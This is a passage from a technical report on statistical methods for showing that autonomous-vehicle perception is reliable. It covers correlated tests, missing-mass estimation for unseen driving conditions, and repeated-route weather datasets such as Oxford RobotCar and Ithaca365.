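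Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study an assessor who thinks that the tests are probably independent but isn't certain. They use a model with two unknowns. One is x, the probability of failure in a test. The other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n tests without a failure is then

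(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ equals 1, the expression in square brackets is 1, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − x for any number of tests. A system with a failure rate of 10% would then have a 90% chance of passing a million tests. An example is a car that fails in the weather on one day in ten and whose testers collected all their data on a single day.

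The researchers combine this model with the worst-case method of conservative Bayesian inference. In their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, which means that failures tend to cluster. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence that the system meets its target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. They prove that confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero and the prior distribution for the failure rate is continuous.

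Salako and Zhao's follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In one example, the design goal is one failure in 100,000 tests, and the system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000, but one who gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35% can claim only that the rate is below about one in ten.

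Long clean records are rare even for good systems. A system that exactly meets the design goal has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a system with a 10% failure rate and fully correlated tests has a 90% chance. After a million tests, the first system's chance drops to about 1 in 22,000, while the second's is still 90%. A clean record of that length therefore favors the pessimistic explanation, that the tests are correlated and the failure rate is high.

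A real possibility that the software has no faults can prevent the collapse, because perfect software would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao consider this plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a car that relies on machine learning. A few failures can also prevent the collapse, because fully correlated tests would either all pass or all fail, and a mixed record rules that out. In the paper's driving example, a car with a few failures can eventually regain the assessor's confidence through further failure-free miles, though it needs more of them if the failures came in a row.

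This worst case is too pessimistic for most testing programmes. Forty drives on separate days are evidence against one lucky day explaining the whole record, and an assessor could use that evidence to limit the prior. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for such evidence before they rely on a clean record. The model is also crude. It links each test only to the one before and, as the researchers acknowledge, can't represent failures that return with seasonal bad weather. Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall for a vehicle's safety monitor, and mention that persistent driving conditions can produce long stretches in which even an unreliable monitor makes no errors.

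### Predictions for a new group

Other statisticians have developed methods for data that come in groups, such as several measurements on each patient. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) aim for a range that contains an observation from a new group with at least a chosen probability. They assume that the groups are a random sample from a single population, and that the observations within each group are independent draws from that group's own distribution. The distributions can have any shape.

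Suppose the groups are drives and each observation is the error in a pedestrian's measured distance. One of the paper's methods picks one frame at random from each drive, ignores the rest and sorts the errors by size. With 40 drives, its 95% range runs from the smallest of the 40 errors to the largest. With fewer than 39 drives, the range has to include every possible error, however many frames each drive has.

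Dunn and colleagues also test ways of using more of the data. Repeating the random pick many times and combining the results gives more stable ranges. This method is proven only to keep misses within twice the intended share, but in simulations the share stayed close to the intended one. Averaging the distributions of all groups gives narrower ranges, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without limit. In simulations, it fell short of a 90% target when there were about 35 groups or fewer.

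Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use all the frames without letting long drives dominate. They train a model on some groups and measure its errors on the others, called calibration groups. Each calibration group gets the same total weight, divided equally among its observations. An infinitely large error gets the same weight as one group, to allow for the unseen group. The method needs at least 19 calibration groups to give a finite error limit with a 95% guarantee.

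Exchangeability is the assumption that swapping two groups, or two observations within a group, would not change the probability of the data. Successive video frames violate it because neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones, but a team can fix this by shuffling the frames within each drive. Exchangeability between drives is harder to achieve. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues scheduled their drives to capture different times of day, and recorded heavy snow before and after ploughing. This is a sensible way to collect varied data, but it doesn't produce a random sample of ordinary driving.

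The guarantee is also an average over all possible new groups. If 5% of drives were in snow, a 95% range could be wrong in every frame of every snowy drive and still meet the guarantee. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for repeated measurements of the same input. It limits how unevenly the errors can fall. Repeated drives don't quite fit that case, because the camera image of a junction differs each time.

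Neither method certifies a failure rate. A team could define a failure as an error above one metre and check whether the predicted range stays below that. But the smallest failure probability that Lee and colleagues' method can support is 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration groups. With forty drives, that is 2.4%, and reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 drives. The figure is also an average over all the recordings the team might have made, so it lacks the separate confidence level that certification requires. If the claim is about new roads, the groups are routes, and one route gives no useful range.

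### Redundant sensors in the same fog

The earlier example of two sensors in snow showed that shared weather can make joint failures far more common than the product of the sensors' average failure rates. The size of the difference depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose fog occupies 1% of driving time, and a camera and a lidar each fail independently in 10% of fog and never otherwise. Their joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their average rates of 0.1%.

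For two sensors with the same average failure rate p,

joint failure rate = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is now the correlation between the sensors' failures. In the fog example ρ is about 0.1, and the second term is roughly a hundred times larger than the first. When the weather stays the same throughout each drive, and each sensor fails independently from moment to moment within it, this is the same ρ as in the design effect. Two sensors in one fog resemble each other for the same reason as two frames in one fog. If both sensors fail in exactly the same patches of dense fog, ρ is 1 and the joint rate rises to one in 1,000, so the second sensor adds nothing. Separate tests of each sensor would give 0.1% in all these cases. They might not even show that: if one day in a hundred is foggy all day, 40 drives on separate, randomly chosen days have a 67% chance of including no fog.

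Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much redundancy would reduce the testing needed if failures were independent. They start from the 4 deaths per billion km on German roads in 2019. In their least demanding case, automated cars must be ten times safer than that, and perception is allowed to account for half of the remaining risk. The limit is then one fatal perception failure in 5 billion km. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 15 billion km without such a failure. Labelling the images would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

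If two independent subsystems can each detect other road users alone, the failure rate of each only has to meet the square root of the limit, or about one failure in 71,000 km. The tester raises the confidence for each to 97.5% so that both claims together hold with 95% confidence. Each subsystem then needs about 261,000 km without a failure. Even with separate test drives for each, the total distance is about 1/28,700 of the earlier figure.

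Their experiments give little reason to expect such independence. They trained neural networks to classify small images, including handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the design and the starting values. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. The team also imitated different sensors by showing the networks up to five flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the combined system still performed worse than it would have with independent errors.

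If the correlation were also 0.6 in the driving example, the two subsystems would fail together about once in 118,000 km, which is about 42,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, each subsystem would have to be nearly as reliable as the whole system, and testing them separately would take more driving than testing a single system. The 0.6 comes from simple image tasks in which errors are common, so it may not apply to rare errors on the road. But even a far smaller correlation would be a problem, because the joint failure rate stays within twice the rate for independent failures only if the correlation is below about 0.000014.

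## Estimating how often unseen conditions will occur

Forty drives of one route can easily include no fog, and they may miss other conditions too. The simplest check is to list the conditions that might matter and count how many of them appear in the data.

### Counting cells in a grid

Suppose a team distinguishes five kinds of weather, three of light, four types of road and three levels of traffic. A grid with one cell for each combination has 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 cells. Adding four states of the road surface raises this to 720, and adding the four seasons raises it to 2,880. If each drive falls into one cell, 40 drives can fill at most 22% of the 180 cells, 6% of the 720 and 1.4% of the 2,880.

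These percentages are unweighted, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Some cells, such as heavy snowfall on a dry road, will stay almost empty however long the team drives. Suppose the 20 most common of the first grid's 180 cells make up 90% of all driving. A dataset with only the other 160 cells would miss that 90% but fill 89% of the grid, compared with 11% for a dataset with only the 20 common cells.

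*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a proposed framework for approving automated vehicles that requires the test scenarios to cover the operational domain adequately, so the choice of coverage measure could affect approval. Weighting the grid's cells by the operational profile requires a probability for every cell, including those the team has never recorded. A grid also has no cell for a condition that nobody thought of, such as wildfire smoke.

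### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all conditions absent from the data, without listing those conditions. The method comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose condition c occurs on any given drive with probability p(c), and the drives are independent. The chance that n drives all miss it is (1 − p(c))ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

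Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))ⁿ.

The chance that the condition occurs on exactly one of the n drives is n × p(c) × (1 − p(c))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all conditions gives the expected number of conditions seen exactly once, and dividing by n gives

Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent. The team can't calculate the first, because it doesn't know the probabilities, but it can count the conditions it has seen once. Therefore

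missing mass ≈ (conditions seen exactly once) / (number of drives).

The Good–Turing estimate is the share of drives whose condition appears on no other drive in the data. Each of these drives would have shown a new condition to a team that had made only the other drives.

Suppose a team records 12 combinations of weather and light over 40 drives. Four combinations occur once, three occur twice, one occurs three times, and the other four occur five, six, seven and nine times. The estimated missing mass is 4/40, or 10%, so about one in ten future drives should have a combination the team hasn't recorded.

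### How large the error can be

An estimate from 40 drives is rough. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) calculated the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate across all possible probabilities. For large n, it is about 0.62/n. For 40 drives this is about 0.0154, and the square root gives a typical error of about 12 percentage points, which is more than the 10% estimate itself.

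A single estimate can be further off than that. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often large errors can occur for a given mean squared error, allows an error of up to 56 percentage points at 95% confidence. A cautious team could then claim only that the missing mass is below about 66%. It would need about 6,200 drives to reduce the typical worst-case error to one point.

The worst case requires many possible conditions. According to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, it arises for 40 drives when there are about 47 equally likely conditions. If only ten conditions are possible, his formula puts the largest typical error at about 7 points. He also gives an approximation that the team can apply to its own counts:

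mean squared error ≈ [2Φ₂/n + (Φ₁/n)(1 − Φ₁/n)] / n,

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the expected numbers of conditions seen once and twice. Using the observed four and three in their place gives a typical error of about 8 points.

A better formula would help only a little. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below about 0.25/n for every set of probabilities, which for 40 drives again corresponds to a typical error of about 8 points. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a program that repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the best. The formulas it found had a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good–Turing's, which would reduce a typical error of 12 points to 11.

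### Finer conditions give a different answer

The estimate also depends on how the team names its conditions. The table uses the same 40 imaginary drives throughout.

| What defines a condition | Conditions recorded | Seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Weather and light | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| Weather, light, traffic and road surface | 26 | 18 | 45% |
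| Date and time of the drive | 40 | 40 | 100% |

All four figures follow from their definitions, but the last is useless because every future drive will have a new date and most dates make no difference to a camera. For a claim about failures, a condition should group drives on which the system performs about equally well, and nobody knows those groups before testing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A team that logged only weather and light would not have listed clothing as a condition.

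### When to stop collecting

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, look for a point when a team can stop recording. They compare types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, to the stickers in a football album. The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many random stickers a collector must buy to complete the album.

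Nobody knows how many types of scenario occur in traffic. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one imaginary scenario type and choose a probability for it. They then simulate random draws to find how many samples it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with 95% or 99% probability. A team can stop collecting data once it has more samples than this and has found no new type while collecting them.

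In one example, a team has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. If the imaginary type has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a complete set takes 46,561 samples at 99%, so the team has enough. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, it takes about 513,000 samples, and the team has to continue recording. The researchers made up the frequencies in this example and acknowledge that choosing the imaginary type's probability in advance is difficult.

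The calculation shows that a type as common as 1 in 10,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of going undiscovered. They misread this confidence level when they conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such undiscovered type exists.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, the result is close to the zero-failure bound, with a first sighting in place of a first failure. It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a type with probability p at least once. If a condition occurs on 1% of drives, the team would need 299 random drives to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, and about 915 to have the same chance of recording it at least five times.

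Hauer and colleagues assume independent samples from every part of the system's task, and they warn against recording only one straight 10 km stretch of motorway. They add that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Repeated drives of a single route come close to what they warn against.

### Enough data on familiar events

A dataset can contain every type of event and still show too little of how each type varies. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using 60 hours of driving by 20 people, which included about 2,800 instances of braking without a full stop. They described each instance by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed, and estimated the distribution of these three numbers. They measured the dataset's completeness by the expected error of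 this estimate.

For an error threshold of 0.003, about 800 instances are enough if the deceleration is independent of the two speeds. If all three may depend on one another, about 28,000 are needed, ten times what the team had. Dropping the independence assumption raised the required number by a factor of 35, even though the correlation between deceleration and the speeds was fairly low.

In their experience, a threshold of about 0.001 is necessary to analyse unusual cases accurately. Extending their fitted curves to that threshold gives a requirement of roughly 54,000 instances with the independence assumption and 13 million without it. At the rate in their data, collecting those instances would take about 1,200 or 270,000 hours of driving, respectively. Both estimates lie far outside the recorded range, so they mainly show how quickly the requirement grows.

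The method applies only to events the team already has a name for. De Gelder and colleagues leave the search for unknown scenario types to later work, and compare it to estimating how many species a biological survey has missed.

### The heavy tail of surprises

The coupon-collector calculation can rule out one fairly common unknown type, but it does not determine the combined probability of a very large number of rare types. Koopman argues that this is the main difficulty in automated driving. He expects unusual events to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each event is very unlikely but there are so many that their combined risk is significant.

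Many unseen conditions are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, in which case the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. The person may also be a construction worker holding a portable sign, in which case the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any good dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, so checking for each object separately would find nothing missing.

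*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an earlier piece on Koopman's argument, warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The table shows why with an invented example. In both columns, a surprise occurs on 1% of drives, and the team makes 100,000 drives and perfectly fixes every kind of surprise it meets.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | A million kinds of surprise |
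|---|---|---|
| Probability of each kind | 1 in 10,000 drives | 1 in 100 million drives |
| Kinds met in 100,000 drives | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Chance of an unfixed surprise afterwards | About 1 in 2 million drives | Still about 1 in 100 drives |
| Good–Turing estimate | Close to 0 | About 1% |

The team meets about 1,000 surprises in either case. If there are 100 kinds, it meets each about ten times and solves the problem. If there are a million kinds, it rarely meets the same kind twice, and a thousand successful repairs leave the risk nearly unchanged. Both cases assume that every repair works, but Koopman notes that retraining a system on a difficult case doesn't always work.

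Koopman has no measured distribution showing that real roads resemble the right-hand column, and his view that companies cannot catch all such cases is a judgement from experience. Based on the last row, a team could check by tracking the share of conditions seen only once as its data grow. If that share keeps falling, the tail is probably manageable at that level of detail, but if it hardly changes over many more drives, that would support Koopman's view.

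### Blind-spot mass

A single recording of a condition is rarely enough to train or test a detector. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of samples, τ, and add up the probability of all states that fall short of it:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x with fewer than τ samples.

A state here is what this report calls a condition. Blind-spot mass is the missing mass when τ = 1, and 100% minus coverage when τ is higher.

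Their main result is that 94.9% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five samples. They found this same figure in two unrelated datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and the other of 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They take this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

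The hospital figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times, while the other 14 had at most two codes between them. A high figure is expected when so few admissions are divided among so many possible diagnoses. For the wrist sensors, the researchers reached 95% by dividing device tilt and movement intensity into fine steps.

Blind-spot mass also depends on how states are defined. A third dataset, of movement recordings from two people, has 14 states if only the activity counts, 44 if tilt is added and 78 if intensity is added as well, and blind-spot mass rises with each addition. With the activity alone, every state has at least 15 samples, so blind-spot mass at a threshold of five is zero. None of the datasets includes driving, so neither 95% nor zero can be assumed to hold for driving.

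Another weakness of the calculation is that, although the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, it estimates each state's probability as its share of the samples, so a state with no samples gets a probability of zero. At a threshold of one, the result is therefore always zero, no matter how much is missing from the data.

The Good–Turing method avoids this. In its general form, which Lee and Böhme set out, the estimated total probability of conditions seen k times is (k + 1) times the number of conditions seen k + 1 times, divided by n. For the 40 imaginary drives, the two calculations give these results:

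| Estimated probability of conditions with | From observed shares | From Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|
| No drives | 0% | 10% |
| Fewer than five drives | 32.5% | 45% |

A team that requires five drives per condition would report 67.5% coverage by the first calculation and 55% by the second. The second also has a large sampling error, but it at least allows for conditions the team has never met.

### Why seasonal driving breaks the assumptions

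All these estimates treat the drives as independent random draws from the operational profile. But teams that record a route through the seasons usually choose which days to drive, often to capture particular weather. If all 40 drives took place in summer, perhaps no condition would occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would then be zero, even though the team had not yet driven the route in winter.

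Careful planning can instead raise the estimate. Suppose the team with four conditions seen once adds six drives, each in a different rare condition not yet in the data. The data now cover more of the operational profile, so the true missing mass has fallen. But ten of the 46 drives now have a condition seen only once, so the estimate rises from 10% to 22%.

Weather that lasts across several drives causes a further error because those drives are not independent. The design effect reduces the value of many frames from one drive for the same reason. If the team drives the route in the morning and evening of 20 days and the weather lasts all day, each kind of weather appears at least twice. No condition then occurs exactly once, so the estimate is again zero, even if one kind of weather appeared on only one day. Counting days instead of drives corrects this but halves the sample.

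Counting conditions can't make up for having recorded too few winters. Suppose freezing rain falls in one winter out of five, independently from year to year. A single winter of recording then has an 80% chance of missing it, however many drives it contains, and two winters have a 64% chance. With only one winter in the data, each condition particular to that winter has occurred once in a sample of one, so the formula gives a missing mass of 100%.

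Choosing dates at random and driving in any weather would remove the bias that planning introduces. The estimate would then apply to other days of that year on that route, but not to a second city, which has its own operational profile, or to a winter unlike the recorded one.

Unseen conditions may also differ from the recorded ones in ways that no label captures. Good–Turing estimates their total probability without identifying them, and it leaves out any new situation logged under an existing label.

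### Meeting something new and failing in it

In the weighted sum for the failure rate, the missing mass gives only the combined share of the unseen conditions, not the failure rate in them:

λ = (1 − m) × λ(seen) + m × λ(unseen),

where m is the missing mass and each λ is the chance of a failure on a drive. Pal and colleagues use the same sum for accuracy and speak of a ceiling that coverage imposes, but the ceiling is low only if the system does badly in poorly covered states. A detector may handle an unrecorded mixture of drizzle and twilight perfectly well.

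If the limit is one failure in 10,000 drives and the missing mass is 10%, the system can fail on at most one in 1,000 drives in unrecorded conditions, even if it never fails in recorded ones. A team with no evidence about unrecorded conditions would have to show that the missing mass itself is below 1 in 10,000. It could fix its list of conditions after the first 40 drives and count each new condition as a failure. The zero-failure bound then requires about 30,000 further random drives with no new conditions.

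## Recordings of one route across weather and seasons

The weighted sum for the failure rate requires a separate rate for each condition, including the rare conditions in a dataset. Repeated drives allow a matched comparison of these rates at the same places under different conditions.

Suppose a detector's error varies between places with variance σ² in both sun and snow, and the two errors at any one place have a correlation of r. Comparing n places in sun with n other places in snow gives a difference in mean error with variance 2σ²/n. Comparing the same n places in both conditions gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/n. If r is 0.8, using the same places cuts the variance to a fifth, the same reduction as using five times as many places. More snowy drives are still needed, because anything peculiar to one drive affects all n places together.

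### The datasets and their rare drives

Oxford RobotCar is an early large example. An automated Nissan Leaf drove through central Oxford about twice a week for a little over a year, in heavy rain, snow, darkness and direct sun (Oxford Robotics Institute, *1 Year, 1000km*). *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) contains repeated drives in Toronto, where winter is harsher. *4Seasons* (Wenzel, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers nine settings around Munich, from a parking garage to a motorway. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) uses the Toronto car on a wider range of roads.

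| Dataset | Route | Drives | Period | Labels | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford RobotCar | 10 km | About 100 | Nov 2014 to Dec 2015 | Vehicle position | 1 | Some | Some |
| Boreas | About 8 km | 44 | Nov 2020 to Nov 2021 | Position; objects in 7,111 lidar sweeps | Several | Several | Some |
| Ithaca365 | 15 km | 40 | A year and a half | Position; road in 14,750 images; objects in 7,000 images | At least 5 | At least 5 | At least 5 |
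| 4Seasons (test recordings) | Nine settings | 19 | Mar 2020 to May 2021 | Position | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Boreas Road Trip | Nine routes, 2 to 58 km | 60 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | Position | At least 5 | None listed | None listed |

The Boreas length is the average per drive, and some Boreas drives took other routes. The Ithaca minimums come from the road test, which used five drives in each of five kinds of weather.

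Even large datasets contain few drives in rare conditions. RobotCar has about a hundred drives recorded over more than a year. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues count only one snow drive among them, and Burnett and colleagues add that the snow was lying on the ground during that drive, not falling.

The counts can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The two snowy test recordings in 4Seasons began an hour apart on the afternoon of 7 January 2021, and the two night recordings began about 20 minutes apart on 10 May 2021. Each pair is close to a single trial for a claim about another snowy day or another night. In Boreas Road Trip, five of the ten drives on the suburban route took place among snowbanks, but Lisus and colleagues attribute those snowbanks to one large snowstorm.

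Labels are even scarcer. Burnett and colleagues recorded falling snow, but all their object labels are from sunny weather, so someone would have to label the snowy drives before counting the cars a detector missed in them. Position labels are enough to test whether a vehicle can estimate its position, but not whether it detected a pedestrian. Of the five datasets in the table, only Ithaca365 has object labels in snow, in rain and at night.

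### Using clear-weather labels in snow

People often can't tell where the road ends in a photograph of a snow-covered street, so Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues drew the road outlines on data from clear weather and transferred them to the other drives. They divided the route into 76 stretches, combined the lidar points from each into a three-dimensional map, and marked the edges of the road on a view of the map from above. Software then estimated the height of the road surface by fitting planes to patches of 150 m².

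For a later drive in snow, GPS gave the car's approximate position. The team refined it with iterative closest point (ICP), which shifts and rotates one lidar scan until its points lie as close as possible to those of another. Once they knew where the camera was, they could project the stored outline into its image, even where snow or a parked truck hid the road. The 14,750 road labels cover 590 places on 25 drives each, so each outline labeled 25 images.

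Repetition can also separate traffic from background. Lidar points that appear in the same spot on every drive probably belong to a wall or a tree, while points that appear only once probably belong to something that moves. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues suggest using this difference to discard false detections, such as part of a building that is detected as a car but stays in the same spot all year.

Transferring labels automatically may make the test easier than real driving. The team kept an image only if its projected outline overlapped the other outlines for that place by at least 80% on average. This check removes wrong labels, but it may also remove images of the places that snowbanks or roadworks have changed most, because alignment is hardest there.

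*Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (Toft, Sattler and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar bias in older tests of visual localization, the task of working out a camera's position from its images. Researchers used to establish the true position by matching visual features between images, which works only when the images look sufficiently alike, so the tests consisted mostly of easy cases. For their own test on the Oxford recordings, Toft and colleagues aligned lidar scans instead. They had to correct many alignments by hand, often because building work or a new road layout had changed the scene.

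### Training in one kind of weather and testing in another

Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues used their object labels to test Mask R-CNN, a widely used neural network that finds objects in an image and outlines each one. They trained one copy on each of five kinds of weather and tested every copy in all five, at places not in the training data. The score is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six types of object and several thresholds for how much a detection must overlap the label.

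| Tested in | Sun-trained | Cloud-trained | Rain-trained | Snow-trained | Night-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 54.3 | 47.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 26.7 |
| Cloud | 47.6 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 40.4 | 27.7 |
| Rain | 38.9 | 33.6 | 46.3 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Snow | 41.1 | 21.4 | 33.2 | 47.0 | 23.7 |
| Night | 29.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 30.2 |

The sun-trained model loses 24.9 points between sun and night. Part of the loss could arise because dark images are harder to interpret, and part because the model had never seen any in training. The night-trained model helps to separate the two:

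54.3 − 29.4 = (54.3 − 30.2) + (30.2 − 29.4) = 24.1 + 0.8.

On these figures, replacing the sunny training images with night images would hardly help at night. The switch raises the night score by only 0.8 points, about 3% of what the sun-trained model loses between sun and night. The night-trained model still scores 24.1 points lower at night than the sun-trained model does in sun.

The split is more even in snow. The sun-trained model loses 13.2 points, and training in snow recovers 5.9 of them, leaving a loss of 7.3. In rain, the sun-trained model loses 15.4 points, and training in rain recovers 7.4 of them, leaving a loss of 8.0.

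Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to new weather is difficult, because the model trained in the matching weather scores highest in every row of their table. But it leads the next-best model by only 0.8 points at night and 0.4 in cloud, and differences that small could be due to chance.

The cloud-trained model's results are another reason for caution. It scores 14.2 at night, less than half the score of the sun-trained model, although both learned from daylight images. If the comparison starts from cloud instead of sun, the loss at night is 33.8 points. Training on night images removes 16.0 of those points and leaves 17.8, so unfamiliarity accounts for nearly half of the loss instead of 3%. Weather alone doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two daylight models. Their training images may have differed in traffic or in the number of pedestrians, or one training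 run may have gone badly. The paper gives only one score for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with retraining.

Several other differences between the tests could have affected the scores:

- **Amount of data.** Most kinds of weather had 1,120 training images and 280 test images, but rain and snow had fewer. A snow-trained model with a full training set might have scored higher, which would attribute more of the loss in snow to unfamiliarity.
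- **Traffic.** If the snowy images contain more distant or half-hidden cars, the score falls for reasons that have little to do with snow.
- **Labels at night.** People drew the object outlines by looking at the images. If a pedestrian in dark clothing was invisible to them as well as to the detector, the test wouldn't count a miss.

### The same split for road and depth

Two other Ithaca tests used equal amounts of data in each condition. In the road test, a model had to mark the road area, including the parts hidden by cars or snow. The depth test used PSMNet, a network that estimates distance from the offset between the left and right camera images. Its error is the percentage of pixels where this offset is wrong by more than three pixels. The last column of the table gives the share of the loss that remains after training on data from the matching condition.

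| Task and condition | Sun-trained, in sun | Sun-trained, in the condition | Trained and tested in the condition | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, night | 54.3 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 97% |
| Objects, snow | 54.3 | 41.1 | 47.0 | 55% |
| Road beyond 30 m, night | 57.3 | 46.7 | 55.1 | 21% |
| Road beyond 30 m, snow | 57.3 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 26% |
| Depth error, night | 9.5% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 30% |
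| Depth error, snow | 9.5% | 24.4% | 21.0% | 77% |

Training on night recordings removes most of the night-time loss for the distant road, but not for objects. This may be because a road's course is easy to infer from kerbs, lamps and buildings, while a dark car may leave few traces in the image. The road labels also came from clear weather and were equally good at night. A team that knows only how a model trained on sunny recordings performs at night can't tell whether collecting night data would help.

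The split also depends on the model. The road figures above are for a network that the Ithaca team designed. An older network scored 49.0 in sun and 22.0 at night, and a copy trained on night data scored 38.2 at night. After night training, 40% of the older network's drop remained, compared with 21% for the Ithaca network.

The scores for matching weather may be too favourable. The number of road images is consistent with training and test images taken at different places on the same 25 drives, although the paper also mentions validation data from different days. If the drives were the same, the snow-trained model was tested in the same snowfall it was trained on. It might do worse on another snowy day, and training on snow would then recover less of the loss.

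Snow may also have affected the depth test's reference measurements, which came from lidar. Burnett and colleagues show lidar scans with many points from snowflakes, while their radar data changed little. If snow was falling during the Ithaca drives, some of the apparent depth errors may be errors in the reference.

### Localization on the Oxford route by day and at night

Toft and colleagues built the RobotCar Seasons localization test from the Oxford recordings. They made a three-dimensional reference map from 20,862 images of one overcast November drive. Nine other drives, one for each condition, supplied the images to be located on this map.

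The table gives results for Active Search, which matches small patches of an image to points on the map and calculates the camera's position from the matches. The narrow limit also requires the viewing direction to be correct within 2°, and the wide limit within 10°.

| Drive | Images | Within 0.25 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 1,449 | 36.2% | 89.4% |
| Dusk | 1,182 | 44.7% | 95.9% |
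| Overcast, summer | 1,389 | 24.8% | 95.5% |
| Overcast, winter | 1,170 | 33.1% | 93.8% |
| Rain | 1,263 | 51.3% | 96.9% |
| Snow | 1,467 | 36.6% | 93.7% |
| Sun | 1,380 | 25.0% | 69.1% |
| Night | 1,314 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Night with rain | 1,320 | 1.4% | 5.2% |

Active Search located 90.4% of images to within 5 m across all the daytime drives, but only 4.3% across the two night drives. NetVLAD, a neural network that uses learned features to look for the most similar stored image, also did much worse at night. It located 91.8% of the snow images to within 5 m but only 15.5% of those from the dry night.

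A difference this large is unlikely to come from chance variation between drives, but the smaller differences are harder to interpret. Active Search did much better in snow than in sun, but according to Toft and colleagues, direct sunlight had overexposed some of the images on the sunny drive. They also attribute the slightly better results on the rainy night to the camera's longer exposure on the dry night, which blurred the images as the car moved. With one drive per condition, the comparison can't separate the effect of rain from that of the camera's exposure that night.

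The effect of darkness also depends on what other information the system has. Active Search treats each image separately and searches the whole map. Toft and colleagues combined images from three cameras along a short stretch of road, using the car's own estimate of its motion to link them. This raised the share of night images located within 5 m from 4.3% to 22.9%. Restricting the search to the right part of the map, as a rough GPS position would allow, raised it to 42.2%. A car normally has both a motion estimate and a rough position, so the single-image result overstates how often it would lose its position.

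All these figures are from 2017 and describe the methods of that time. In *4Seasons*, the first paper on the Munich recordings, Wenzel, Wang and colleagues (2020) also criticise the test as quite small, with many blurred images and reference positions too inconsistent for precise matching between seasons.

### Later results from Munich

In 2023 tests by Wenzel and colleagues, SIFT, an older hand-designed way of describing image features, located 4.0% of images from a night drive through Munich's old town within 1 m and 5°. A combination of two neural networks, SuperPoint and SuperGlue, located 58.4% of images from the same drive. The Oxford test used a different city and different error limits, so its results can't be compared directly with these. But the Munich results show that performance at night depends heavily on the method, so the Oxford figures don't measure a fixed effect of darkness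 on all systems.

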